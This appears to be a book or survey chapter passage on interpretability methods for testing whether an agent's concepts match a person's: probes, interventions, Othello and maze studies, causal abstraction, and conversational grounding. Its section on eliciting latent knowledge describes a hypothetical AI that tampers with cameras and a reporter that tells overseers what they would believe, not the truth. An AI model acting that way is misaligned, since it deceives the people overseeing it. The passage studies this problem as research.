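An agent can also answer correctly without locating the labelled part in the image. *GroundBench* (2026) tested eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on what a robot should do with an object. When the question didn't name the relevant part, no model did better than a constant answer that ignored the image. Naming the part raised accuracy by 0.32 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all eight models then did better than the constant answer. But a part's name can suggest the action, as "button" suggests pushing. The benchmark also includes questions that name a different part of the same object. A model that changes its answer has responded to the name, but it may not have located the part in the image.

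As with reasoning shortcuts, behaviour can't distinguish two concepts that pick out the same things in every tested scene. A contrast scene may fail to separate readings that its designer didn't think of. In two of Zhang and colleagues' five tasks, the moved object happened to be where another task's target had stood in training, so an arm that closed there might have been repeating the other task. When they excluded those cases, π0.5's successes fell from 42 to 29.

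## Reading the labels from inside the agent

An engineer with access to the robot's software can look for the labels in its internal activity instead of waiting for it to fetch the wrong thing. In principle, this could show which of several possible meanings the robot has given a label, even when no test scene has distinguished them. If the robot's "mug" label depends on a variable for handles, the engineer might find that variable even if every mug so far has had a handle.

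A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers have no names, so the engineer has to work out which of them, or which combination, corresponds to "mug".

### Training and scoring a probe

The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a label from the activations. The engineer shows the robot many photographs, records the activations z at one layer and pairs each record with the owner's answer to "is this a mug?". The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and answers "mug" if

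u · z + b > 0,

where u is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts u and b until the answers match the owner's as often as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each photograph lies along it. A non-linear probe puts a small neural network between the activations and the answer, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

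The engineer then scores the probe on photographs it wasn't trained on. A high score could still reflect what the probe has learned rather than how the robot represents mugs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

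Their remedy is a control task, which keeps the inputs but replaces the correct answers with random ones. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that it kept in every sentence. The model can't have represented these random assignments, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

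| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear one could have got most of its score by memorising words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

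In the kitchen, a control task would give each of the 20 objects a random "yes" or "no" that stays the same in every photograph. If a probe learns those answers nearly as well as it learns "mug", it may be recognising each object individually. The engineer can also leave some objects out of the probe's training and test it on those, since memorising the other objects doesn't help with a new one.

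*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks may be too easy because they always assign a word the same answer, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although other evidence suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore better treated as a warning than as proof that a probe has failed.

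A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which steps in a model's written reasoning contained information that would help it answer directly. Earlier steps helped more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a step's position. The control shuffled the labels among steps at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. If most of the owner's mugs are on one shelf, the engineer could similarly shuffle the labels among objects on the same shelf.

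### Changing the variable

Even a selective probe shows only that information about mugs is present. The robot's activations may also carry information about the colour of the wall, which it never uses to decide anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) sets out three conditions for saying that an internal variable represents a property:

- The variable carries information about the property.
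- The system uses that information to perform its task.
- The variable can misrepresent the property, for example by having its "mug" value when the camera is pointed at a jug.

An intervention tests the second condition. The engineer shows the robot a glass, changes the activations so that the probe outputs "mug", and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the robot then puts the glass with the mugs, and still handles it with the same care, the engineer has good evidence that the robot uses this variable in the way its label implies. If nothing changes, the robot may not use the information, or it may have a second copy that the engineer missed.

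Interventions don't replace probes, because an intervention can also work where a probe fails. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) cites work in which a direction could steer a model's behaviour even though a probe could not read the corresponding concept from it.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

A network that plays the board game Othello has become the standard example of both methods. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

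In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict legal next moves in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played, such as "D3, E3", without the rules or a view of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a version whose training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

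The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes never got their error rate below 20%, not much better than the 26.7% they achieved on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes got it down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. The model seemed to track the board in a form that no simple weighted sum could recover.

Interventions showed that the model also used this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for positions that could never arise in a legal game.

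A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with each disc labelled "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time at its best layer, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only 75%.

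The reason is simple arithmetic. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Then the colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

colour = m · t.

No weighted sum of m and t gives this product in all four cases. A weight on m that identifies colours correctly on black's turns reverses them on white's turns. A linear probe for colour can therefore identify empty squares but does little better than guess the colours of the rest. About 53% of squares are empty, so it would score roughly 76%, close to what the researchers found.

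The new labels also made interventions easier. To change whose disc was on a square, Nanda and colleagues only had to add the probe's "mine" direction to the activations, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

The first linear probes failed because they were trained on the labels a spectator would use. A network that only has to find legal moves doesn't need colours, since the rules are the same for both players. Similarly, a kitchen robot might represent which side of its own camera an object is on, while its owner uses "left of the stove" as seen from the door. A linear probe for the owner's "left" could fail whenever the robot turned round, even though the robot had all the information it needed. A failed probe is therefore evidence only that the robot doesn't encode that particular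 label in a form that kind of probe can read. Before concluding that the robot lacks the concept, the engineer should try labels that suit the robot's task and point of view.

### What later Othello studies add

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes of chess-playing language models also succeeded with the labels "mine" and "yours" but failed with "white" and "black".

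More recent studies have examined how the Othello network stores the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions its probes used for each square, then trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the chance level for three possible answers, so the layer contained no second linear copy of the board. The test could have missed a non-linear copy. Separate probes also treat "mine on D3" and "mine on E3" as unrelated labels, so *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for a structure in which the square and the disc's owner are distinct concepts.

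The network may not always rely on its map of the board, even when the map is good. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares remain empty. Their interventions still worked late in the game, averaging 0.112 errors, so the network probably uses more than one method. A robot could likewise use its "mug" variable when loading the dishwasher but go by position when clearing the table, so an intervention in one task doesn't establish what the robot uses in another.

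### Finding the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agents often went to the corner instead. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether they failed to detect the cheese or detected it and went to the corner anyway. To find out, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network inside one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

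The researchers first looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from that point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese, even after they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it.

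About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values. The researchers inspected these by eye and found 11 whose high values tracked the cheese's position. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the values in all 11 with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly through the cheese's position, though other features of the maze had some effect.

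The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer. The agent then often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This failed for some targets, particularly those far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

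This agent had something that fits the label "cheese", but it didn't always go to the cheese, so teaching it more about what counts as cheese might not have helped.

### Comparing distances instead of variables

Unlike probes and interventions, which look for a particular label, representational similarity analysis compares two whole systems. For each pair of objects in a set, the researcher measures the distance between the agent's activations. The human distances usually come from an odd-one-out task, in which participants see three pictures and choose the one least like the others. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances, so the variables in the two systems don't need names and can be of different kinds.

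That makes the method convenient, but it can miss a swapped label. Suppose the owner and the robot represent three kitchen objects at the same distances from each other, and the robot has the words "salt" and "sugar" the wrong way round.

| Pair | Owner | Robot, matched by object | Robot, matched by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt and sugar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Salt and kettle | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sugar and kettle | 6 | 6 | 6 |

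The correlation is 1 when distances are matched by object, because that matching ignores the words. Matching by word doesn't reveal the swap here either, since the two jars are equally far from the kettle. If both parties placed the salt at a distance of 7 from the kettle and the sugar at 5, the correlation would fall to 0.79 when matched by word but stay at 1 when matched by object. So a comparison of distances can reveal a swap only if it uses the words and the swapped objects are at different distances from some other object.

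In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) show how much the ordinary score can miss. They compared 27 image models with people's judgements of 1,854 objects, based on 4.7 million odd-one-out choices. Most of the trained models scored about 0.4 to 0.5, whether or not they had learned from labels or captions.

The researchers then stopped assuming that the dog in one system corresponds to the dog in the other. An algorithm had to match the objects using only the distances within each system. For one version of CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, it matched 26.2% of the objects correctly, compared with about one in 1,854 by chance, and the wrong matches were often similar things. For SimCLR, which learns from pictures alone, it matched none correctly. The ordinary scores of around 0.4 and 0.5 did not show how large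 this gap was. For some CLIP models, the algorithm matched about half of the objects to the right broad category, compared with about 15% by chance.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found that models and people differ most over broad distinctions. One image model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar. The researchers fitted a "teacher" model to human judgements, used it to generate many more judgements, and trained other models on them. They then tested how often each model picked the same odd one out of three images as most people did, which would happen 33% of the time by chance.

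| Pictures to compare | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | Up to 94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models could exceed the level of agreement among people because the researchers compared them with the majority's answer, and individuals sometimes disagree with the majority.

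Fitting a model to human judgements makes some scores hard to interpret. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that fitting a linear transformation to people's choices made the distances in very different models more similar. If the transformation is used only in the evaluation, the robot doesn't act on the improved representation. This objection applies less to Muttenthaler and colleagues, who changed the models themselves and found that the models also got better at other tasks.

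A list of distances doesn't fully capture people's similarity judgements either. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Tversky's evidence that these judgements depend on context and on which item comes first. The owner might find the measuring jug very similar to a mug when pouring coffee but not when weighing flour.

Another approach is to measure how well each party can use the other's representations. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2022), in *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play*, acknowledge that nobody can read off a person's internal encoding as a list of numbers, so they propose a "pragmatic" score. One party encodes an input, the other classifies it from that encoding, and then they switch roles. The score is the average accuracy in the two directions. For the swapped jars, it would be 50%, because the owner would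 correctly name what the robot had encoded, but the robot would classify the owner's encoding of the salt as sugar.

### Training a reporter

It would be simpler if the agent could report what its variables meant. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center considered how to train part of the system to do this. They imagined an AI system that predicts what cameras will show if it carries out a plan, and chooses plans that lead to good-looking pictures. Some plans would achieve this by tampering with the cameras. The system's internal state might contain the fact that the cameras had been tampered with, even though nobody could tell from the pictures.

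The proposed solution adds a reporter, which takes the system's internal state and a question in ordinary language and gives an answer. People train it on situations simple enough for them to know the answer. However, two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the internal state and reports them. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe from seeing the pictures and reports that.

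Suppose the system is guarding a diamond, and the question is whether the diamond is still there.

| What happened | What the picture shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | What people would mark as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it | An empty stand | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief took it and tampered with the camera | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

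People can check only the first two situations, and both reporters give the same answers in those. The third is a contrast scene, but people can't mark it correctly because they don't know about the tampering. If it ends up in the training data, they will mark "yes" as correct and training will favour the human simulator. More questions of the same kind won't help, for the same reason that more ordinary driving scenes don't remove a reasoning shortcut.

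One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary more or depend more on the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which a human simulator imagines several situations that fit the picture and uses the internal state as a source of randomness to choose one. Its answers would vary and depend on the internal state without reporting anything in it. Such a reporter could also be simpler and faster than a direct translator, so rewarding simplicity or speed wouldn't rule it out.

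Later work has made the idea of a reporter partly practical. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer a wide range of questions about another model's activations. The tests include questions about information that is in the activations but not in the text given to the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it, including directions related to truth that researchers found without giving a probe the correct answers.

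These results support the assumption that there is something to translate, but it is harder to establish that a given reporter translates it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that models that describe activations in words didn't need the activations on some existing tests. They could get the answer from the original input, much as a human simulator gets its answers from the picture. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines another problem, which is that an oracle can fail to put into words a concept that is present in the activations.

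A useful check is to ask a second reporter, which receives only the camera image, the same question. If the two answer equally well, the first may not be reading the robot's activations. If the first does better on cases people can check, that is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the first would answer correctly when the camera has been tampered with.

### When any network fits any account

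Interventions can test whole procedures as well as single labels. An engineer might suppose that the robot first decides whether an object is a mug, then puts mugs on the top shelf and other objects in a drawer. This procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a step in it always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, such as a glass, and replace the value in the part that is supposed to hold "mug" with the value from a run on a mug. If the network follows the procedure, it should now put the glass on the top shelf. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

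A concept may be spread over many activations, so the researchers usually look first for an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activations z as a new list, φ(z), in which a few entries hold the concept. They swap those entries, reverse the map to recover activations, and let the network finish its computation. They train φ until the swaps have the effects the procedure predicts.

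Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if φ can be any reversible function. Some φ will then make almost any procedure for a task fit almost any network that performs it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
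- The steps of the procedure fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that φ can recover the exact input from the activations, and the third ensures that φ can find activations that lead to any answer the procedure requires. The map can therefore carry out the procedure itself. Like Putnam's permutation argument, the result shows that if any correspondence is allowed, one can be found to fit almost anything.

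The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't perform the task. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The procedure checks the order of the names, then picks one. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in language models with random weights when φ was flexible enough. These models had learned nothing, so φ must have supplied the procedure. In a separate task, checking whether pairs of items were equal, random networks reached more than 80%.

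An engineer who finds a perfect match between the owner's label "mug" and something inside the robot therefore has to ask how flexible a mapping was used to find it. The same question applies to a non-linear probe, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks were an early attempt to answer it.

### What restrictions restore, and their price

Researchers most often restrict the test to linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't compute complicated functions of them. This makes the test informative again. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues examined, a linear map gave a nearly perfect match only after full training, and its accuracy followed the model's progress at the task. An eight-layer non-linear map gave a nearly perfect match throughout, even before training began.

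Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that the network encodes its concepts linearly. Networks appear to encode some concepts in other ways, and a linear map would miss these, as the first linear probes missed the colours in Othello. The restriction also isn't a complete safeguard. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more believable but say that they can't justify this formally.

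*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a further limit by using linear maps that can't magnify a faint signal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network a concept is. It examines a stricter definition that assigns each concept a separate block of variables, which makes the result easier to interpret but excludes networks whose concepts overlap.

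The engineer can also leave the map unrestricted and limit the claim to certain inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs by whether interventions have the predicted effect, which identifies subsets where a proposed procedure fits almost perfectly. For the kitchen robot, this might show that "mug" works as the owner expects only for vessels with handles. That result fits the standard of agreement for stated scenes. Someone still has to propose the procedure, and the tests so far have mostly involved simple procedures with one internal variable.

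Testing on new inputs is the best check on all of these methods. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low, so it had not found anything general about how the model handled names. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that the theorem's strange mappings give control over a network in principle, but argues that they explain little unless they predict what the network will do with new inputs.

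An engineer can apply this to the kitchen by fitting the map on some of the 20 objects, then testing it unchanged on the rest and on the enamel camping cup. If switching off the cup's "mug" variable makes the robot stop treating the cup as a mug, the variable probably reflects how the robot handles mugs in general. If the switch works only for the objects used to fit the map, the engineer has probably overfitted the map to those objects.

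## Finding and repairing mismatches in conversation

Anyone can look for mismatches by talking to a robot, while few owners can inspect its activations. People routinely find mismatches with each other by checking and correcting as they speak. Conversation can also hide a mismatch, because two people may finish a check believing they agree while thinking of different objects.

### How people settle on a name

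The classic experiment used 12 abstract figures made from the seven pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) tested eight pairs of students, with a screen between the partners and an identical set of figures for each. One student, the director, had the figures in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

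The figures had no ordinary names, so the students had to invent some. One director introduced a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, it was just "the ice skater".

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Figures placed after one description and a simple acceptance | 18% | 84% |
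| Figures for which the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |
| Figures for which the director checked again after the matcher had accepted | 35% | 5% |

In each case, one partner proposes a description and the other accepts it, questions it or offers a different one. They keep revising it until both accept the result, then reuse it. Either partner may supply the final version. For example, when a director compared one figure to someone carrying an object like an upside-down hat, the matcher asked whether it was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed and used the matcher's description in the next round.

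Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this by a principle of least collaborative effort: partners try to minimise their combined work. A speaker can therefore offer a rough description and let the listener improve it, which is often quicker than working out a perfect one alone. Earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer support the idea that listeners matter, since speakers shortened their descriptions over time only if the listener could reply.

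Within each round, descriptions also became shorter as figures were used up and the remaining ones became easier to identify. This could help explain the short names, but the effect had shrunk by the sixth round. Descriptions became 4.6 words shorter with each successive position in the first round and only 0.4 words shorter in the sixth. An eight-word description has less room to shrink than a 41-word one, but the drop was also smaller as a proportion of the average length. By then, the pairs were relying mainly on names they had already agreed on.

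The pairs put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place, so their names worked, but partners can use a name successfully without sharing a concept. One director called a figure "your monk and my machine-gun" because the partners had never come to see it the same way. The pairs also agreed on only 12 particular figures. Nobody asked which other shapes either partner would have called an ice skater, so the experiment gives evidence that partners shared referents but doesn't show much about whether they shared extensions.

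*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a later experiment in which one pair needed 54 words and six turns to refer to a figure at first, but four words and two turns by the sixth round. An owner and a robot could save as much effort with "the guest mug", provided the first, longer exchange settled which mug the phrase meant.

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, explain why a lack of objections doesn't show that a listener has understood. If Ann says "She's leaving", Bob may think that she means Diane when she means Connie, or that Connie is leaving her husband when she is leaving her job. He has no reason to object, so he and Ann now have different beliefs about what they have agreed. People therefore look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a reply that makes sense. In one recorded conversation, a man asks how much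 Norman gets off and hears "only Friday and Monday". If the answer had been a sum of money, he would have known that his question had been misunderstood.

### Two meadows on one map

Positive evidence can mislead too, when a reply makes sense under both interpretations. To find out how often this happens, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, analysed the MapTask corpus of 128 conversations, published in 1991. In each conversation, an instruction giver describes a route marked on one map, and a follower tries to draw it on another. Neither can see the other's map, and the designers deliberately made the maps differ.

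Older annotations of the corpus identified landmarks by name, so two vans on the same map counted as one landmark. Li and colleagues gave each van its own identifier. They then had the language model GPT-5 record, for every expression that referred to a landmark, which one the speaker meant and which one the listener took it to be. GPT-5 reached its answer through five yes-or-no questions:

- Was the speaker only asking or denying that a landmark existed?
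- Did the listener's response give any evidence of how they took the expression?
- Did the listener process it without mishearing or asking for a repeat?
- Did the listener link it to a particular landmark?
- Was that landmark missing from the listener's own map, so that the listener had to imagine it?

Of 13,077 expressions, 924 (7.1%) first appeared to be misunderstandings. Most of these involved landmarks with the same position and icon on both maps but different names, such as "old mill" and "mill wheel". Partners usually soon worked out that they meant the same place, so Li and colleagues merged the names, which left 239 misunderstandings (1.8%). Partners agreed on the landmark for 72.1% of all expressions, and the other 26.0% were unresolved, for example because the listener couldn't find the landmark. Among expressions that the listener had linked to a landmark, the misunderstanding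 rate was about 2.5%.

| How the landmark differed between the maps | Expressions | Misunderstandings | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 8,333 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Different names | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
| On one map only | 2,878 | 93 | 3.2% |
| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |

Landmarks that appeared twice accounted for only 7% of the expressions but nearly half of the misunderstandings. A follower who can see just one parked van has no reason to ask which one the giver means. Different names caused much less trouble, probably because partners notice at once that their words don't match. Many of the remaining errors came from names that sounded alike, such as "white mountain" and "slate mountain" on the same map.

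In one conversation, the giver had two landmarks called "vast meadow", and the follower had only the upper one. The giver mentioned a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower checked the name, "a vast meadow", and the giver confirmed it by repeating it, but they had different meadows in mind. The follower then said the meadow was just below the blacksmiths and carpenters, which was true only of the upper one. The giver accepted this, and for a while they were both talking about the upper meadow.

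| Point in the conversation | Giver means | Follower understands |
|---|---|---|
| The giver first mentions a meadow | Lower meadow | No particular meadow yet |
| The giver confirms the name | Lower meadow | Upper meadow |
| The follower says where it is | Upper meadow | Upper meadow |
| The giver mentions it again, much later | Lower meadow | No particular meadow |

The partners used the location to repair the reference, but neither said that there were two meadows. When the giver later returned to the lower meadow, the follower couldn't locate it. This is a wrong-instance mismatch. The same could happen in the kitchen if the owner has two blue mugs and the robot has seen only one.

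Partners don't always need to repair a name. Li and colleagues grouped repeated references to the same landmark in a conversation into 1,665 series. In 331 of these, the partners never agreed on the landmark. Sometimes they gave up on it, which is reasonable if another landmark will do.

The figures depend on how well GPT-5 interpreted the conversations. One of the paper's authors checked 504 expressions from three conversations, discussing doubtful cases with the others, and found at least one error in 28 of them (5.6%). That error rate is three times the overall rate of misunderstanding, so 1.8% is only a rough estimate. The difference between 12.0% and 0.2% is harder to dismiss, but GPT-5 had been told that some landmarks appeared twice, which might have made it more likely to find misunderstandings there.

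GPT-5 also missed some mismatches. In one conversation, the giver mistook the finish for the start, and the partners had different ideas of their position for nearly half the conversation. GPT-5 didn't detect this from the beginning, partly because it could see both maps and overestimated how much each person knew. It also worked from transcripts, in which a doubtful "mmhmm" looks the same as a confident one.

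### Conversations between people and machines

A person and a machine can also see different parts of a scene. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with 40 people, who each solved puzzles with the language model GPT-4.1 by text chat. A helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a worker had to recreate it from a set of 24 pieces, many of which looked similar. People played the helper in half of the sessions and the worker in the other half. The helper also received pictures of the worker's progress in half of the sessions.

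After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more. The same pieces appeared again in new arrangements, so the partners could agree on names and reuse them. Poelitz and colleagues compared the results with earlier findings about pairs of people.

| Expected from studies of human pairs | Found with people and GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| More accurate when the helper can see the work | Yes |
| More talk when the helper can't see the work | No significant difference |
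| More questions and corrections when the helper can't see the work | Fewer |
| Fewer errors with practice | No significant change |
| Partners develop a common set of short names | Little evidence, and few phrases were common to both |

When people were helpers and could see the work, they shortened their messages with practice. GPT-4.1 tended to repeat full descriptions, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", even after "the checkerboard" would have been clear.

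The clearest convergence was one-sided, with some people adopting the machine's labels. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it had to use identification numbers to move the pieces, and it sometimes mentioned them in its messages. Some people then began using the numbers too, in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". A number is a precise label for the machine, but the person has to remember which piece it belongs to or ask for a list. Adopting a machine's labels can avoid a mismatch, but the person then does most of the work of matching labels to things.

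Corrections didn't always last either. In one session, a helper told GPT-4.1 to place a piece, then had to tell it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat that correction in a later puzzle. When GPT-4.1 was the helper and couldn't see the work, one person asked it, "is that right?" It replied that it couldn't see their progress and went on to the next piece, though it could have asked them to describe what they had placed.

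These results show how a pair can leave ambiguities unresolved when nothing makes the errors visible. They aren't a good guide to current systems, because newer models have replaced GPT-4.1, and Poelitz and colleagues stress that other models or prompts could behave differently. The experiment also had only ten people for each combination of role and view. No human pairs did the task by text, so some of the differences could come from typing instead of talking.

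Poelitz and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Jones and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, in which people and AI systems came to use the same expressions for objects during a conversation. Poelitz and colleagues caution that a model may do this just by repeating words already in the text, which wouldn't show that it links them to the right objects. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found vision-language models poor at following other people's conversations about objects.

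According to Poelitz and colleagues, Corti and Gillespie found in 2016 that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they believed they were talking to an AI system. If the robot doesn't ask and the owner doesn't correct it, a mismatch can persist through a lot of conversation.

### Measuring what teammates know

Teams need a shared mental model as well as agreed names. Researchers check for one by interviewing the members, comparing their answers to questionnaires, or having experts code recordings of the team at work. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) point out in *Are you with me?* that these methods usually produce a single score after the task, which doesn't show what the members disagreed about or when.

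Such scores relate to performance in human teams. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz cite work by Mathieu and colleagues from 2000 in which teams with more similar mental models coordinated better and got better results, particularly under time pressure or in ambiguous situations. However, in a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that the combination performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Poor common ground is one possible reason, but comparing performance can't establish that.

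Another measurement method is to pause the task and ask the person questions about it. Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, used this method to test whether a robot could work out what a person knew. In their video game, a person and a simulated robot cooked soup together without communicating, and the person could see only part of the kitchen. Every 30 seconds, the game stopped and showed the person two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was. Gervits and colleagues had given robots shared mental models in 2020, but Kolb and Feigh say earlier experiments of this kind used simpler settings than theirs.

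The robot's model of the person started from its own map of the kitchen. The robot updated this model only with things that it knew about and that were within the person's view, then used the model to predict the person's answers. Errors in the robot's map can therefore carry over into its model of the person. In one case, the person put a plate down where the robot couldn't see it, so both the robot's map and its model of the person's beliefs still had the plate in the person's hands.

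Across 30 people, the predictions matched their answers about 55% to 75% of the time, even when the robot could see the whole kitchen. Guessing alone would produce some matches, and near misses earned half a point. Restricting the robot's view didn't lower the scores significantly, so hidden objects weren't the main problem. The person had usually been able to see the relevant change but still answered incorrectly. Likewise, an owner who was facing the shelf when the robot put a mug there may not know where the mug is.

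Kolb and Feigh also gave the reconstructed scene to GPT-4, which predicted people's answers about as well as handwritten rules did. Kolb and Feigh made all these predictions after the games had finished, so the experiment doesn't show whether the team would have cooked better if the robot had used them to decide what to do.

### Detecting discrepancies in what a team says

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz propose keeping a separate list of each team member's beliefs, goals and commitments, and updating the lists after every contribution to the dialogue. A program can then compare the lists and sort the differences into four types.

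| Type | Definition | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | One member believes something and another believes the opposite | The owner thinks the dishwasher is clean; the robot thinks it isn't |
| Omission | One member lacks a belief that another has | The owner knows that the blue mug is chipped; the robot doesn't |
| False belief | A belief conflicts with the established facts | The robot thinks the mug is on the shelf, but it is in the sink |
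| Unsupported belief | Nothing available confirms or contradicts a belief | The owner thinks a guest took the mug |

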